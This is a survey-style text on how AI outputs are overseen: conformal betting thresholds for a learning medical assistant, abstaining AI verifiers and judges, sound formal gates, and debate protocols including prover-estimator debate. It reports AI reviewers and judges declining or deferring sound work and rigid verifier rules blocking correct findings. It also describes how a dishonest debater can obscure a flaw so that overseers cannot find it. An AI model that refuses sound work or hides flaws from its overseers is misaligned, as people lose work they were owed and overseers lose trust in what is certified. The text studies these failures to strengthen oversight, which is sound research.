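A one-off calibration assumes that the system stays the same. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a hospital whose medical assistant keeps learning from the hospital's own data. The contract requires the share of released answers that fail a rule-based check, such as one on drug dosages, to stay at or below 5% at all times. The assistant's outputs change after every update, and the hospital looks at the running error rate repeatedly. A bound with a 5% chance of failing at any one look has a larger chance of failing at least once over many looks.

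Khosravi and Huo treat each output as a bet on whether a threshold is safe. Each candidate threshold has a score that starts at 1 and changes only with outputs that the threshold would release. With a 5% budget and a stake of 0.5, a sound output multiplies the score by 1.025 and a faulty one multiplies it by 0.525. If exactly 5% of outputs are faulty, the average multiplier is

0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1,

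so the score has no tendency to grow. If more than 5% are faulty, it tends to shrink. A result known as Ville's inequality states that such a score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how long the betting goes on. Once a threshold's score does reach 20, the hospital can use it with 95% confidence. That would take 122 sound outputs in a row, and each fault costs about 26 sound outputs' worth of progress. With several candidate thresholds, each needs a higher score, and the system uses the most permissive one that has reached it.

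The resulting guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, but it lets the error rate exceed the budget by an amount that shrinks as the system releases more outputs. The hospital's contract does not allow any excess. In the main experiments, on medical, legal, financial and other questions, none of 480 simulated streams went over budget, but this count excluded the first 500 releases of each stream, and the hospital also wants to prevent early failures. In 15 of the 48 combinations of dataset and budget, the system met its budget by releasing nothing.

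The guarantee also requires that a threshold stay roughly as safe as it was when it passed. For less stable systems, Khosravi and Huo propose discarding all approvals at set intervals and starting again. Each restart takes about 100 to 400 outputs.

### Checking the outputs that the system withholds

In this design, the confidence threshold determines which outputs the system releases, and the rule-based check, which Khosravi and Huo call the verifier, serves as the audit. The verifier also has to run on withheld outputs, because a more permissive threshold would release some of them, and nobody can tell whether that would be safe without knowing how many of those are faulty. If the verifier ran only on released outputs, the system could never move to a more permissive threshold, and a system that started with no approved threshold would never release anything.

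A deployer who can run the verifier on every output before release can withhold whatever fails, so the betting method is most useful when the check comes late or is too expensive to run every time. If it is too expensive, the deployer can check a random share of all outputs and give each result more weight to account for the unchecked ones. The table shows how much this sampling weakened the results on streams of 2,000 maths answers with an error budget of 40%.

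| Share checked | Output at which the first threshold passed | Outputs released | Runs that went over budget at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 92.8% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 86.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 70.6% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 46.7% | 6 of 20 |

Checking a tenth of the outputs made the first approval take ten times as long and halved the number of releases. The average error rate among released answers fell from 30.7% to 17.8%, but more runs exceeded the error budget, probably because the running error rate varies more when the system has released only a few answers.

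### An average over similar cases

If a threshold is calibrated once and new outputs come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, at most a share α of the outputs above the threshold will be faulty. This guarantee does not cover outputs below the threshold or a system that learns to produce faulty work that scores well.

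The calibration labels determine what counts as "faulty" here, so the guarantee does not cover faults that the labels miss. For Jung and colleagues, "faulty" means disagreeing with the majority of annotators, who can be wrong. In the main tests by Badshah and colleagues, another language model supplied the labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer.

An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. Khosravi and Huo broke down the results of one experiment, which had an error budget of 40%, by the difficulty of the maths problems. On the easiest problems, the system released 88% of its answers, and 11% of those were wrong. On the hardest, it released only 6%, but 49% of those were wrong, well over the budget that it met overall.

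The theoretical guarantees for fixed calibration don't apply when the source of outputs changes, and the experimental results are mixed. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, and the judges still met their targets in more than 90% of runs. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later and got many different pages, but error rates stayed within the limits. Both changes were mild, since the questions came from the same sources. Khosravi and Huo tested harsher changes, such as easy questions followed by hard ones. An established method that also sets its threshold once from calibration data then had an error rate as high as 31.8%, although every error limit in those tests was 20% or lower. Their own method never exceeded the limit, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16 tests.

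Now consider a user who asks only rare questions. Suppose that 1% of an overseer's certified outputs answer such questions, and that 30% of those are faulty, compared with 0.2% of the rest. The overall fault rate is then

0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.2% ≈ 0.5%.

An audit of 300 random certificates would find no faults about 22% of the time. The deployer could then correctly report a fault rate of at most 1%, even though nearly a third of the certified answers this user receives are faulty.

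The audit would include only about three answers to rare questions. Even if all three were sound, they would bound the fault rate for rare questions only at 63%. A 1% bound takes about 300 clean audits of rare questions, and random sampling would need about 30,000 audits to find that many. Sampling rare questions on purpose would take far fewer audits, but the deployer must know in advance which groups to look for. A separate betting score for each user would remove that requirement, since a threshold that lets through so many faults would be very unlikely to pass on this user's own outputs. But each user would then need enough checked outputs for a threshold to pass, and people who ask only occasional questions might never have enough.

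## How AI verifiers behave when they are allowed to decline

Many AI verifiers have no externally set, calibrated threshold for when to abstain. Some decline because their instructions allow it, and others because an output does not pass a fixed checking procedure. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether these verifiers decline on the right cases.

### An answer that must pass at every step

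In Theoria, a verifier by Saldivar and Slivinski, one model solves the problem, searching the web if needed, and another rewrites the solution as a series of states that list what the argument has established so far. Each step to a new state carries one of three justifications: a cited result, a computation, or a fact stated in the problem. Other models then check whether the justification accounts for everything that changed in the step. For example, a step from *ax* = *bx* to *a* = *b* should fail unless an earlier step established that *x* is not zero, a condition that a reader could easily overlook in ordinary prose.

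If a check fails, another model decides whether the objection is pedantic. The system can also repair the argument or look for a new answer, up to a fixed number of attempts. It certifies the answer only if every step passes in the end.

Theoria certified 105 answers in the test on 185 exam questions, and 96 of them matched the answer key, a precision of 91.4% (95% confidence interval 84.5% to 95.4%). Some of the nine mismatches may be errors in the key. Saldivar and Slivinski put all nine to a panel of four AI judges, which clearly favoured the key in one case and Theoria in two, and reached no consistent verdict in the other six.

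Before any repairs, 27.5% of the solver's answers that the verifier declined to certify were wrong, compared with 7.6% of those it certified. The other 58 of the 80 declined answers were correct, so a decline is only weak evidence against an answer. Saldivar and Slivinski also report error rates of 42.5% and 26.6% for declined answers, from different gradings, and they use the 42.5% figure when they state that declined answers were five times as likely to be wrong. For the unrepaired answers, the ratio is about 3.6.

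Theoria often declines to certify an answer because the argument is hard to put into its format. On a second set of 65 graduate-level science questions, it certified 34 answers, 33 of them right, but 26 of the 31 answers it declined were also right. It certified all 7 answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry, where reasoning about a synthesis is hard to break down into citations and computations.

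### A plain judge with permission to abstain

Saldivar and Slivinski also tried a much simpler verifier on the 185 problems. They told a single model, Claude Opus, to certify an answer only when highly confident and to abstain when uncertain. In a separate test, they had Opus and GPT-5.5 each give every answer a confidence score, and counted the 105 highest-scoring answers as certified to match Theoria's coverage.

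| Verifier | Certified | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoria | 105 | 96 | 9 | 91.4% |
| Opus, told to abstain if uncertain | 148 | 134 | 14 | 90.5% |
| Opus, 105 highest scores | 105 | 97 | 8 | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5, 105 highest scores | 105 | 98 | 7 | 93.3% |

When Opus could choose whether to abstain, it did so on only a fifth of the problems. Its abstentions were well placed, since about 44% of the answers it declined were wrong, but it still certified 14 wrong answers. Whether this is too lax depends on how much worse it is to certify a wrong answer than to abstain. Opus issued 43 more certificates than Theoria and made 5 more errors, so Opus is the better choice unless an error is at least 8.6 times as bad as an abstention. In most settings where anyone would pay for this kind of checking, an error is probably much worse than that.

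At equal coverage, the plain judges did at least as well as Theoria. The differences are too small to be statistically meaningful, and Saldivar and Slivinski concede that precision alone does not justify using Theoria. Opus ranked the answers well enough but was worse at deciding where to stop certifying, which a deployer can fix by setting a threshold.

Theoria had an advantage on errors that are hard to see. Saldivar and Slivinski generated 95 proofs with one planted error each. GPT-5.5 caught 90 of the errors when it checked step by step and 79 when it judged each proof as a whole. The entire difference came from unstated assumptions (29 of 32 against 20) and invented citations (20 of 20 against 18). The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors, circular arguments and misapplied theorems. Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted roughly this pattern. An unstated assumption becomes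 visible only when the checker has to account for every change, while a wrong number is visible in any format. None of the errors came from a system trying to fool these checkers, which would be a harder test.

### Firm verdicts on conflicting evidence

On exam problems, a judge has to base any abstention on its own uncertainty. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied cases where the evidence gives a reason not to decide. AI judges read real-world claims and evidence that human annotators had collected, then chose between "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence". The last two verdicts neither approve nor reject the claim, so an overseer could treat both as abstentions.

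One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels the evidence as conflicting. A panel of three models returned "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

The panel gave a firm verdict on 28 of the 150 claims labelled "conflicting" (18.7%). Four newer models, each judging alone, gave one on 21.3% to 48.0% of them. The same problem occurred with claims labelled "not enough evidence", where the panel gave a firm verdict on 6 of 35 (17.1%) and the newer models on 8.6% to 28.6%.

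These rates would be higher with a less careful prompt. In the full instructions, Xu explained when to use "conflicting", told the judges not to pick a side when the evidence was mixed, and included three worked examples. When Xu cut the instructions down to the four labels with a brief explanation of each, all four newer models gave firm verdicts on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

The judges may have overlooked the conflict, or they may have recognised it and picked a side anyway. To find out, Xu asked each model in a new conversation whether the evidence contained material on both sides, with a quotation for each. Only two models answered reliably enough to pass checks that Xu had set in advance. GPT-5.6 Terra had given firm verdicts on 44 claims with conflicting evidence, and it identified the conflict in 29 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Both models could usually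 identify the conflict when asked directly, but they may not have noticed it while reaching the verdict.

Asking the models to list the evidence for each side before giving a verdict partly helped three of the four. With this method, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer firm verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence, but it also wrongly called the evidence conflicting on 11 more of the claims with clear evidence. Much of the change was therefore a general shift away from firm verdicts.

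Requiring a confidence of at least 0.90 cut the panel's firm verdicts on conflicting claims from 18.7% to 10.7%, but it also cut correct verdicts on 100 clear claims from 78 to 65. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly gave a firm verdict on a conflicting claim and 0.93 when it correctly decided a clear one. Because the scores barely separate the two groups, calibrating the threshold would not change this trade-off.

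All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, which may not be reliable. When two people relabelled 20 of the claims, they agreed on only 10, and they never both thought the conflict should stand. So some of the firm verdicts may have been reasonable readings of the evidence.

### When the record leaves things out

Much of the evidence an overseer needs to judge an AI agent's plan does not exist until the agent acts. Han and colleagues found that models limited to "accept" and "reject" turned down many sound plans for lack of evidence. They then repeated the test with a third option, "defer", for cases with too little information to approve or fault an action.

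Llama-3.3-70B reviewed plans from a customer-service agent for an online shop. Each review covered one to eight planned actions. In the faulty plans, the last action contained a planted error, such as cancelling another customer's order. The reviewer could not see the results of earlier actions in the same batch, because the agent had not carried them out yet. There were 200 faulty plans but only 31 sound ones.

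| Actions per review | Sound plans deferred | Faulty plans deferred | Sound plans rejected, among those decided | Faulty plans rejected, among those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 16.1% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 19.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 32.3% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 79.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 41.5% | 47.1% | 77.8% |
| 8 | 61.3% | 38.0% | 75.0% | 92.7% |

The reviewer often declined to decide when it had to check many actions at once, but the decisions it still made became much less reliable. With eight actions, it decided only 12 of the 31 sound plans and rejected 9 of those 12.

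If the deployer blocked every deferred plan, reviews of eight actions each would block 61% of the sound plans and 38% of the faulty ones. If one plan in ten were faulty, only about 6% of the blocked plans would be faulty, which is lower than the 10% rate among all plans. With two actions per review, the figure would be 25%. A deferral can therefore be a warning sign or mildly reassuring, depending on how many actions each review covers. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few sound plans.

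Missing evidence explains most of this. In 93 of the 95 deferrals on eight-action plans, the reviewer cited an observation it lacked. In the version without "defer", the reviewer rejected 94% of sound eight-action plans, but 29% when Han and colleagues showed it what the earlier actions would have returned. A deployer cannot normally supply those results in advance, but can have the agent submit fewer actions at a time.

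The pattern was weaker in a second setting, where agents wrote programs that used several apps. The reviewer deferred on 29% of the sound eight-action plans. When it did decide, it distinguished sound plans from faulty ones about as well with eight actions as with one. This test had 200 sound plans, so its estimates are more precise than those from the first setting.

An overseer can also lack evidence because it receives a shortened record of what an agent did. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) showed AI verifiers about 2,200 test cases from four collections of agent runs, each in full and in shortened form. One shortened version replaced several operations with a single summary action. Another gave only the result for the part of the work done by a second agent, and a third replaced the earlier history with a marker.

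Sheshanarayana and Goli counted only cases that a verifier had judged correctly from the full record, so any failure came after the record changed. The table shows the results, averaged over seven models, when a summary action replaced several operations.

| Instructions to the verifier | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Cite evidence and assess whether it is sufficient, then judge | 10.6% | 24.0% |
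| Do the same, then re-examine the judgment | 9.4% | 39.9% |

Verifiers that judged directly almost never abstained, even though part of the record was hidden. Asking them to assess the evidence first prevented about 5 wrong verdicts per 100 cases but left 23 more cases without a verdict. Having them re-examine their judgment prevented roughly one more wrong verdict and left another 16 cases without a verdict. The comparison is rough because the initial group of correctly judged cases differed somewhat between sets of instructions. In a fourth setup, verifiers could request the hidden part of the record but still lost or reversed 25% of their correct verdicts.

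Averages hide large differences between models. On one collection, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost or reversed 6.4% of its correct verdicts when it judged directly and 95.2% when it had to assess the evidence first. Its accuracy with the full record was the same either way, so a test on full records would not have revealed the problem.

Restoring the hidden material recovered 85.5% of the failures across all versions. In a smaller test with two models, Sheshanarayana and Goli checked whether asking again would have recovered as many. A second attempt with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33% of the failures, while the full record recovered 74% to 83%. Some failures therefore came from unstable answers, but most depended on the missing evidence.

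### Strict judges and rigid rules

Verifiers can also abstain when the evidence is sufficient. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested judges on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, the dataset that Xu used, and mixed the human-collected evidence with irrelevant passages. A 9-billion-parameter model gave the right verdict on 186 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family did so on 156. The larger model answered "not enough information" on 151 claims and the smaller one on 93, although only 45 claims had that label. When the larger model did decide, it was right slightly more often than the smaller one (81% against 75%).

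The larger model often followed its instructions more literally. One claim said that two named men had received prison sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but did not name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the dataset's annotators had, while the larger one declined because nothing in the evidence linked the names to the event. The larger model's answer would be better for a newspaper about to print the names. The prompt had also been developed with the smaller model, so a different prompt might have narrowed the gap between the two.

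The same study tested a more elaborate procedure called a Tribunal. Two models propose quotations supporting or opposing the claim, and an auditing model judges what each quotation shows without being told whether it was offered for or against. A program then works out the verdict, or abstains if no quotation passes. Across six combinations of models, the Tribunal reached a firm verdict on about half of the claims, and 77% to 81% of those verdicts were correct.

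Some of the Tribunal's abstentions came from its program's rules rather than from doubt. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, but the evidence contained three figures between 8.2% and 10.9%. Three of the single judges correctly refuted the claim, while the Tribunal abstained with every combination of models. In one of these hearings, the auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but the program blocked the finding because the claim did not state a time period. Rules like this blocked 6% to 15% of all proposed findings even though the auditor agreed with those findings.

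The larger judge was more reluctant than the small one to give a firm verdict, whether or not it had sufficient evidence, and it did not seem much better at telling the two conditions apart. Declining despite sufficient evidence might be worth accepting in a judge that was good at recognizing insufficient evidence. When the researchers removed the relevant passages, the small judge still gave a firm verdict on 43 of the 300 claims and the larger one on 21. Two versions of the Tribunal did so on 38 and 25. Many of these verdicts were correct, perhaps because a model knew the answer or an unrelated passage happened to help.

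### Requiring several verifiers to agree

A deployer can also make a system more cautious by requiring several verifiers to approve an output. Saldivar and Slivinski combined Theoria's certificates with the 105 answers that each of the two plain judges scored highest.

| Rule for certifying | Certified | Right | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three approve | 67 | 65 | 97.0% | 36.2% |
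| Theoria and Opus approve | 77 | 74 | 96.1% | 41.6% |
| At least two of the three approve | 109 | 102 | 93.6% | 58.9% |
| Any of the three approves | 140 | 125 | 89.3% | 75.7% |

Requiring all three verifiers to approve an answer left only two errors, but it certified 31 fewer correct answers than Theoria alone. Requiring two of the three to approve gave slightly higher precision and coverage than any single verifier. These differences amount to a few problems, and Saldivar and Slivinski calculated them afterwards from the same 185 problems, so they need confirmation on new ones.

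The value of agreement between verifiers depends on whether they make different mistakes. At least one of the three erred on each of 15 problems, and all three erred on 2 of those. If their errors were independent, even one error shared by all three would be unlikely. Both are disputed problems that the panel of AI judges could not settle, so the answer key may be wrong.

Choosing models from different developers does not guarantee that they avoid shared mistakes. In the AVeriTeC study, the larger judge from Alibaba's Qwen family and a Google Gemma judge of similar size were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The large and small Qwen models were both wrong on only 88 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 65.

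A majority vote can also override a judge that has good reason to abstain. Xu looked at 27 conflicting claims on which the panel of three had wrongly given a firm verdict. In 13 of them, one judge had declined to take a side and the other two had outvoted it. In the other 14, all three judges had given the same firm verdict, so no voting rule could have prevented the error. If a single vote for "conflicting" had been enough to block a firm verdict, the panel would have given firm verdicts on 10.0% of the conflicting claims instead of 18.7%. It would also have decided only 67 of the 100 clear claims correctly, down from 78.

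## Verifiers that certify nothing false but leave much undecided

Even when Saldivar and Slivinski required three AI verifiers to agree, 2 of the 67 certified answers did not match the answer key. Under certain assumptions, other verifiers rule out false certifications entirely or make them unlikely for every possible faulty output. The tradeoff is that they leave many sound outputs uncertified.

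### Soundness and completeness

A verifier has soundness if it certifies nothing faulty, and completeness if it certifies everything sound. Many protocols involve chance, so their definitions use probabilities. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider a contest in which one AI system defends a claim and another attacks it. The protocol has completeness *c* and soundness *s* if:

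- for every true claim, a defender who follows the protocol wins with probability at least *c*, whatever the attacker does;
- for every false claim, a defender wins with probability at most *s*, whatever the defender does, as long as the attacker follows the protocol.

Here *c* must be above one half and *s* below it. Repeating the contest and taking the majority verdict moves *c* towards 1 and *s* towards 0.

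A low *s* does not guarantee high precision, because precision also depends on the mix of outputs. In the thousand-output example, where 100 outputs are faulty, a verifier with *s* = 1% would certify at most one faulty output a day on average. Its precision would be 99.8% if it also certified 600 sound outputs, but could be as low as 90% if it certified only nine. Only a verifier with *s* = 0 has perfect precision on every mix.

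A sound verifier cannot be complete if the outputs it checks include programs that can run the verifier. Suppose an AI system writes programs, and a verifier *V* certifies only programs that never delete a user's files. Someone can write a program *D* that runs *V* on *D*'s own code, deletes a file if *V* certifies it, and otherwise does nothing. If *V* certified *D*, *D* would delete a file, and *V* would have certified a faulty program. A sound *V* therefore never certifies *D*, so *D* never deletes anything and is a safe program that *V* fails to certify.

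This is a variant of Turing's argument that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. It shows that every sound verifier misses some program, but which one depends on the verifier. A second verifier that included a proof of *V*'s soundness could certify *D*, but it would miss some other program. For simpler outputs, such as a column of figures that must add up to a stated total, a verifier can easily be both sound and complete.

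### The incompleteness theorem

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that the amount of information in an output limits verification. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits.

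Hasan writes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as a single string *x*. The verifier is a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can list one by one. The theorem states that if the theory proves only true statements, then for every large enough *n* it cannot prove any statement of the form

"*x* complies with the policy, and *K*(*x*) > *n*."

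Suppose the theory could prove, for *n* = 1 billion, that some string *x* needs a program of more than *n* bits. A program could then go through the theory's proofs, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and print the *x* in it. The program needs the axioms, a procedure for listing proofs, and the number *n*, which takes only about 30 bits. If everything else takes 100,000 bits, a program of about 100,030 bits prints a string that the theory has proved needs more than a billion. The theory has therefore proved something false, which contradicts the assumption that it never does.

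Hasan adds a counting argument. If at least a fixed fraction of long strings comply with the policy, some of them must have high complexity, because there are too few short programs to print them all. Hasan concludes from this and the theorem that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant outputs above any given complexity.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem rules out proving compliance and high complexity together, while an overseer only needs to prove compliance. The difficulty comes entirely from proving complexity. Chaitin showed in 1974 that a theory cannot prove *K*(*x*) > *n* for large *n*, whether or not a policy is involved. For example, if the policy is that the string must end in a zero, half of all strings comply, which satisfies the counting assumption. A verifier can certify every one of them by checking the last digit, however complex they are.

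The theorem therefore matters little in practice. Sound verifiers leave real outputs uncertified mostly because a proof would take too much work, or because nobody has expressed the requirement in a form that a program can check. Hasan sensibly recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance, but this works only where compliance is provable, and the theorem leaves open where that is.

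### Formal gates for untrusted work

A sound verifier can check work from a source that nobody trusts. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, describes such a gate for engineering designs. It starts with a requirement *R*, usually in ordinary language. Engineers then approve a formalization *S*, a precise test that stands in for a stated part of *R*. A program *V* applies the test, and the gate releases an AI-made design only if *V* accepts it. If *V* is sound with respect to *S*, then for every valid input and every design,

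*V* accepts the design ⇒ the design satisfies *S*.

The guarantee does not depend on how good the AI system is. If a system got 99% of its designs wrong, *V* would accept few of them, but each accepted design would still satisfy *S*. By contrast, a threshold calibrated on audited outputs is only valid for the system and the kinds of task in the calibration data. Tan doesn't require *V* to be complete. If *V* rejects a good design, the engineers lose time and use a fallback, such as a new attempt or manual work.

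Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. An AI-written program that generates the spar's geometry passed all 23 checks on its first attempt, but one success is too little to estimate how often the gate would reject good work. The procedure abstained on another part of the analysis. Some of the computed stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that they would stay the same if the computer model divided the spar into smaller pieces. The procedure therefore did not pass those criteria and referred them to an engineer.

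The main weakness is the step from *R* to *S*. An engineer might copy a limit incorrectly or leave out the load at which it applies, and a perfectly sound *V* would then accept designs that fail the real requirement. Let γ be the share of accepted designs that satisfy *S* but not *R*, and let *q* be the share of the same cases that the old process would have got wrong. If the fallback does as well as the old process on the cases that the gate turns down, Tan shows that the gate changes the overall share of good designs by

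(share accepted) × (*q* − γ).

Suppose the gate accepts 60% of designs and γ is 1%. If engineers would have got 3% of those cases wrong, the gate lowers the overall error rate by 1.2 percentage points. But if the gate mostly accepts easy designs, on which engineers err only 0.5% of the time, it raises the error rate by 0.3 points. Reviewers can widen the gap by looking only at what they believe the formalization leaves out, because nobody then checks a requirement that the formalization omits but reviewers assume it covers. The gap would also widen if the AI system could alter the specification.

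### Debate over a single step

Many requirements depend on human judgment and have no formalization. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for such cases. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge who could not have worked it out alone decides which is right. Theoretical work on debate usually treats human judgment as an "oracle", a black box that answers any sufficiently small question.

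In a form of debate called cross-examination, one AI system, Alice, writes out every step of a computation. A second system, Bob, either accepts the result or points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's result is wrong, at least one step does not follow from the steps before it, and Bob can win by pointing to that step. He cannot win this way if every step is right.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for a computation made of *m* simple logic operations, the judge reads at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits. Of these, log₂ *m* identify the operation Bob disputes, one gives its claimed result and two give its inputs. A million operations would take 23 bits. They also proved that a similarly small amount of reading is enough for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, but this result assumes that both debaters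 have unlimited computing power.

In the 2023 debate protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is. To check a long legal contract, for example, a person might read only a few sentences. But the debater making the argument must still write it out in enough detail that people could, in principle, check all of it, and for hard problems that could be far too long.

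Recursive debate avoids writing out the full argument. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, Bob disputes one, Alice splits that one, and so on until a person can judge the disputed subclaim. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds, the full argument would have a million end points, but the debate reaches only one.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

Recursive debate works only if the opposing debater can tell which subclaim is false. After running many debates between people, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can build an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate.

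The standard example uses the product of two primes, each 300 digits long. Alice claims that this product is itself prime. Both debaters can quickly find out that this is false by using a fast primality test, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these subclaims is false but not which one. Whichever range Bob picks, Alice divides it into ten again. Bob is in effect guessing among nearly 10³⁰⁰ candidates, so the debate will almost certainly end at a number that is not a factor, and Alice wins.

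The judge cannot solve this by distrusting arguments of this form. If the number really were prime, an honest Alice could make exactly the same argument, and Bob would fail to find a flaw because there was none. A judge who accepts such arguments loses soundness, and one who refuses them all loses completeness. (In this example the judge could simply run the fast test, but most hard questions have no such shortcut.)

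### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives up some completeness to keep soundness. Instead of having to find the flaw, Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round the judge compares Bob's estimate with a human judgment. Alice's reward grows with the error in Bob's estimates, but only if she names the direction of the error correctly.

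Suppose Alice's claim requires all ten subclaims to be true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives every subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but the whole claim no chance. Alice cannot exploit the flaw because she cannot find it either. If she picks a subclaim and says Bob's estimate is too low, she will probably be right, but Bob is off by only ten points, so she earns very little.

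If Alice is honest and knows the answers, Bob cannot win by doubting everything. If he keeps giving true subclaims low probabilities, he will eventually contradict the human judgment. If he changes his estimates partway through, Alice can point out that they don't match his earlier ones. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so Alice's gain from catching Bob outweighs any earlier losses.

For a debate with *d* rounds, the main theorem has two parts.

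- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is "stable" (defined below), Alice can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits Alice's average payoff to *a*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *a* is the share of questions that Alice answers correctly and η is a small margin.

If Alice answers 80% of questions correctly, her payoff is therefore at most 80% of the honest payoff, plus the margin. If the conditions for completeness hold on almost all questions, an Alice trained to the right equilibrium answers almost all of them correctly.

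The soundness part does not require stable arguments or subclaims that anyone can answer, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making the argument more obscure. But it has other limits:

- It holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still win with a particular false claim.
- Bob needs more computing power than Alice. The bound on the extra amount includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.
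- The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs Bob using correct answers that could take an exponential amount of computation to obtain. Ordinary training might not find such a Bob.
- The human judgments in the last round must be correct.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats constructing Bob as an open question and suggests that an exponential procedure is probably unavoidable. It also notes that the theorems guarantee nothing for problems with no perfect answer. Many practical questions are of this kind, so this limit matters for any safety case built on debate.

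### True claims that debate cannot certify

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, a step of the argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold even if the errors are coordinated in the most damaging way. (The first version of the prover-estimator paper used a different definition, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed it.)

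Suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold, has ρ = 100, because if each step has a 1% chance of error and exactly one step is wrong each time, the proof always fails.

Prover-estimator debate rejects a true claim if every argument the prover can find for it is unstable. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of unstable arguments, and the paper suggests giving them to a proof checker such as Lean. Most other arguments also seem to have some unstable steps. UK AISI gives the example of a debater who must interpret the question before collecting evidence. A wrong interpretation can ruin the whole answer, however much evidence the debater collects.

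*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob then calculates ρ from the structure of the argument, and Alice loses at once if ρ exceeds a set limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on it. In the example of the studies, Bob picks a study that Alice calls supportive. If the overall claim is false, Alice must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the studies she calls supportive, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a misdescribed one.

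Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, and the guarantee holds for every individual question. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins. A dishonest Alice loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, so the judge repeats the debate and certifies the claim only if Alice wins every time. The table shows what this would take for an argument with three levels and 99 subclaims at each split.

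| Type of argument at every level | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a false claim in one debate | Debates needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of studies support the claim | 4 | 1 in 64 | about 300 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 580,000 |
| All 99 steps must hold | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

Each debate ends with one human judgment. In the first case, 300 judgments replace checks of 970,299 end points. In the last case, checking every end point directly would take less work. Setting the limit on ρ therefore involves another trade-off, since a higher limit increases coverage by letting more true claims through but requires more debates.

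Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only question the human judge and observe the answers. For the last argument in the table, Bob and the judge would together need about 950,000 checks to be right 99% of the time. The 2023 protocol can shift nearly all of that work to Bob, which may leave the judge little to do, but someone still has to go through almost the entire argument.

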